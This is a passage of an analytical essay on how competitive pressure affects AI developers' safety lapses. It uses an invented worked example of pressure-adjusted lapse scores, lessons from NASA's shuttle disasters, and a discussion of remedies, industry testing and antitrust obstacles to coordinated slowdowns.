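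One child was unusually aggressive in speech when an adult warned him, but not when another child was friendly. A second child showed the opposite pattern. To test whether such patterns were stable, the researchers measured how each child differed from the average child in each situation, then compared two separate sets of occasions. If the patterns were random, the correlation between the two sets would average zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk, so the children's patterns were only partly stable.

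Mischel and Shoda concluded that personality consists partly of stable "if this situation, then this behaviour" patterns. They added that people select, interpret and partly create the situations they face. AI developers do much the same.

A developer's safety culture can be defined in the same way, as a stable pattern of behaviour at different levels of pressure. In its simplest form, the pattern consists of how often the developer lapses when pressure is low and how much its chance of lapsing rises with competitive pressure, which is its **pressure response**. Suppose one developer lapses in 5% of its low-pressure releases and 50% of its high-pressure ones, while another lapses in 25% and 30%. If each makes half its releases under high pressure, both lapse in 27.5% of releases overall, although pressure makes a large difference only to the first.

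On this definition, pressure and culture can both explain the same lapse. To count as culture, a pattern has to recur in later releases and differ from what other developers do, because the definition would be empty if any pattern counted. If every developer's lapse rate rises by 30 percentage points under pressure, the increase is evidence about competition or habits the whole industry shares, but not about any one company's culture.

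### Adjusting a score for pressure

Published adherence scores don't adjust for how much pressure each developer was under. This invented example shows how doing so could reverse a ranking.

| | Lapses at low pressure | Lapses at high pressure | Overall | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2 in 20 (10%) | 2 in 5 (40%) | 4 in 25 (16%) | 25% |
| Developer B | 0 in 5 (0%) | 6 in 20 (30%) | 6 in 25 (24%) | 15% |

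B's lapse rate is lower than A's at both levels of pressure, but its overall rate is higher because it made most of its releases under high pressure. The adjusted score gives the two levels equal weight, so A's is (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25% and B's is (0 + 30) ÷ 2 = 15%. Different weights would change both scores, but the gap would still be 10 percentage points because B's rate is 10 points lower at each level. Both have a pressure response of 30 points.

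The result is fragile because the numbers are small. If A had lapsed at one of its five high-pressure releases instead of two, its adjusted score would also be 15%. Anyone who publishes such a score should publish the underlying counts with it.

A more basic objection is that B may have chosen its high-pressure position. If B had kept its own lapse rates but had A's mix of 20 low-pressure and 5 high-pressure releases, it would have expected 1.5 lapses in 25 releases, or 6%. B's position accounts for the other 18 percentage points of its 24% lapse rate. If B got there by setting reckless launch dates, the adjustment treats the effect of B's own decisions as bad luck, and the public is exposed to all six lapses either way.

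Records of how B set its release dates could partly solve the problem. Suppose they show that B could easily have made ten of its high-pressure releases at quieter times. It would then have had 15 low-pressure releases and 10 high-pressure ones, and its expected number of lapses would have been three. B's choice of dates would account for the other three.

Which score to use depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to know whether future colleagues will keep their safety commitments when a rival launches should look at the adjusted score. A regulator deciding whom to inspect should give more weight to the overall rate, because a developer that constantly puts itself under pressure will probably keep lapsing.

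### Whether pressure excuses a lapse

Pressure is a good excuse if a careful organization would probably have lapsed too, and if the developer neither created the pressure nor could have foreseen it. Few AI lapses meet that last condition, because developers knew they had rivals when they made their promises. In its 2018 Charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI was already concerned about a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions". A surprise like R1 is a better excuse, at least for a few weeks. Even then, the developer would have time to tell the public that it was about to miss a commitment.

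Employees can have a better excuse than their company. For example, a tester given one week to do a month's work is less to blame than the executive who set the deadline. Rasmussen observed that people at work almost never follow written rules exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice. Punishing that person doesn't change the practice.

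Vaughan says two NASA administrators asked her why the agency shouldn't simply replace engineers who had raised concerns and then backed down. She took the question as a sign of how hard it is to recognize the effect of circumstances on individuals. But her point is a weaker defense of chief executives, who create many of the circumstances in which their staff work.

### Choosing a remedy

Different patterns of lapses call for different remedies.

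| Pattern | Remedy it supports |
|---|---|
| Most developers lapse more under pressure, by similar amounts | Rules for all developers, or an agreed slowdown |
| One developer lapses often even when pressure is low | New leadership, and staff with the authority to enforce promises |
| One developer has a much higher pressure response than the others | A safety team with its own budget and the power to stop a launch |
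| One developer keeps putting itself under pressure | Board approval for launch dates and large spending commitments |
| Lapses remain frequent after pressure eases | Outside review of the risks that staff have come to accept |

NASA's experience suggests that changing people and procedures is not enough. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the decision to launch transferred or took early retirement. NASA rewrote its review rules and brought astronauts into management. Its budget rose and then fell, while building the International Space Station created new deadlines. The agency cut its safety staff again. In 2003 it lost Columbia after years of accepting damage from foam, much as it had accepted damage to the booster seals before Challenger.

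NASA never fully tried stronger internal authority, so this doesn't prove that it fails. The commission had asked for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over all the agency's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and the activities that safety staff oversaw at each centre still funded them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar weakness, since the company's leaders appoint its members and can overrule them. Vaughan also cautions that people looking back can't see any accidents that NASA's reforms prevented.

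Rasmussen recommended making the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them, because extra safety margins tend to shrink under pressure. An AI developer could do this by publishing a minimum time for each kind of test. Staff and outsiders would then see when a launch date left too little time for testing.

Rules for all developers address the pressure more directly. In September 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relayed a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Other measures would be needed, including an obligation for developers to fix the faults that testers found. Without that obligation, a developer in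 a close race would still have a reason to launch a model that had failed testing.

Critics object that common rules can protect large companies from competition. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that a ten-person start-up couldn't comply with rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size. Revenue thresholds like the one in California's SB 53 partly address this objection. Stokel-Walker also highlights a conflict of interest, since large American developers would benefit commercially from rules that held back cheaper Chinese models. A rule can therefore reduce the pressure to skip tests either by making every developer run them or by keeping rivals out, and only the first improves safety without protecting the companies that asked for the rule.

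Antitrust law is an obstacle to agreed slowdowns because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead lists an agreement to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold as one way developers could cooperate. But in June 2026, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested.

On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they endorsed slower development on 12 September. The subscribers say a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other paying customers nationwide.

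The subscribers suing the developers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Under the collective action argument, competition discourages companies from doing this. The subscribers also cite, as evidence of coordination, a July statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The statement also supports the claim that staff at more than one company felt the pressure.

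The lawsuit may fail. The leaders publicly supported a general idea, and Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators, so a court might find that they had agreed on nothing specific. But as Felstead argues, even the possibility of legal action can deter companies from cooperating on safety. He suggests new legislation modelled on laws for joint research and information sharing, along with clearer guidance from regulators. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The subscribers told the court they didn't object to companies seeking an exemption or new regulation, so a slowdown with government approval would avoid their main complaint.

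A developer can also reduce the pressure it creates for itself without anyone else's agreement. It can wait to announce a launch date until its testers have finished, and give its safety team a budget that product managers can't cut.
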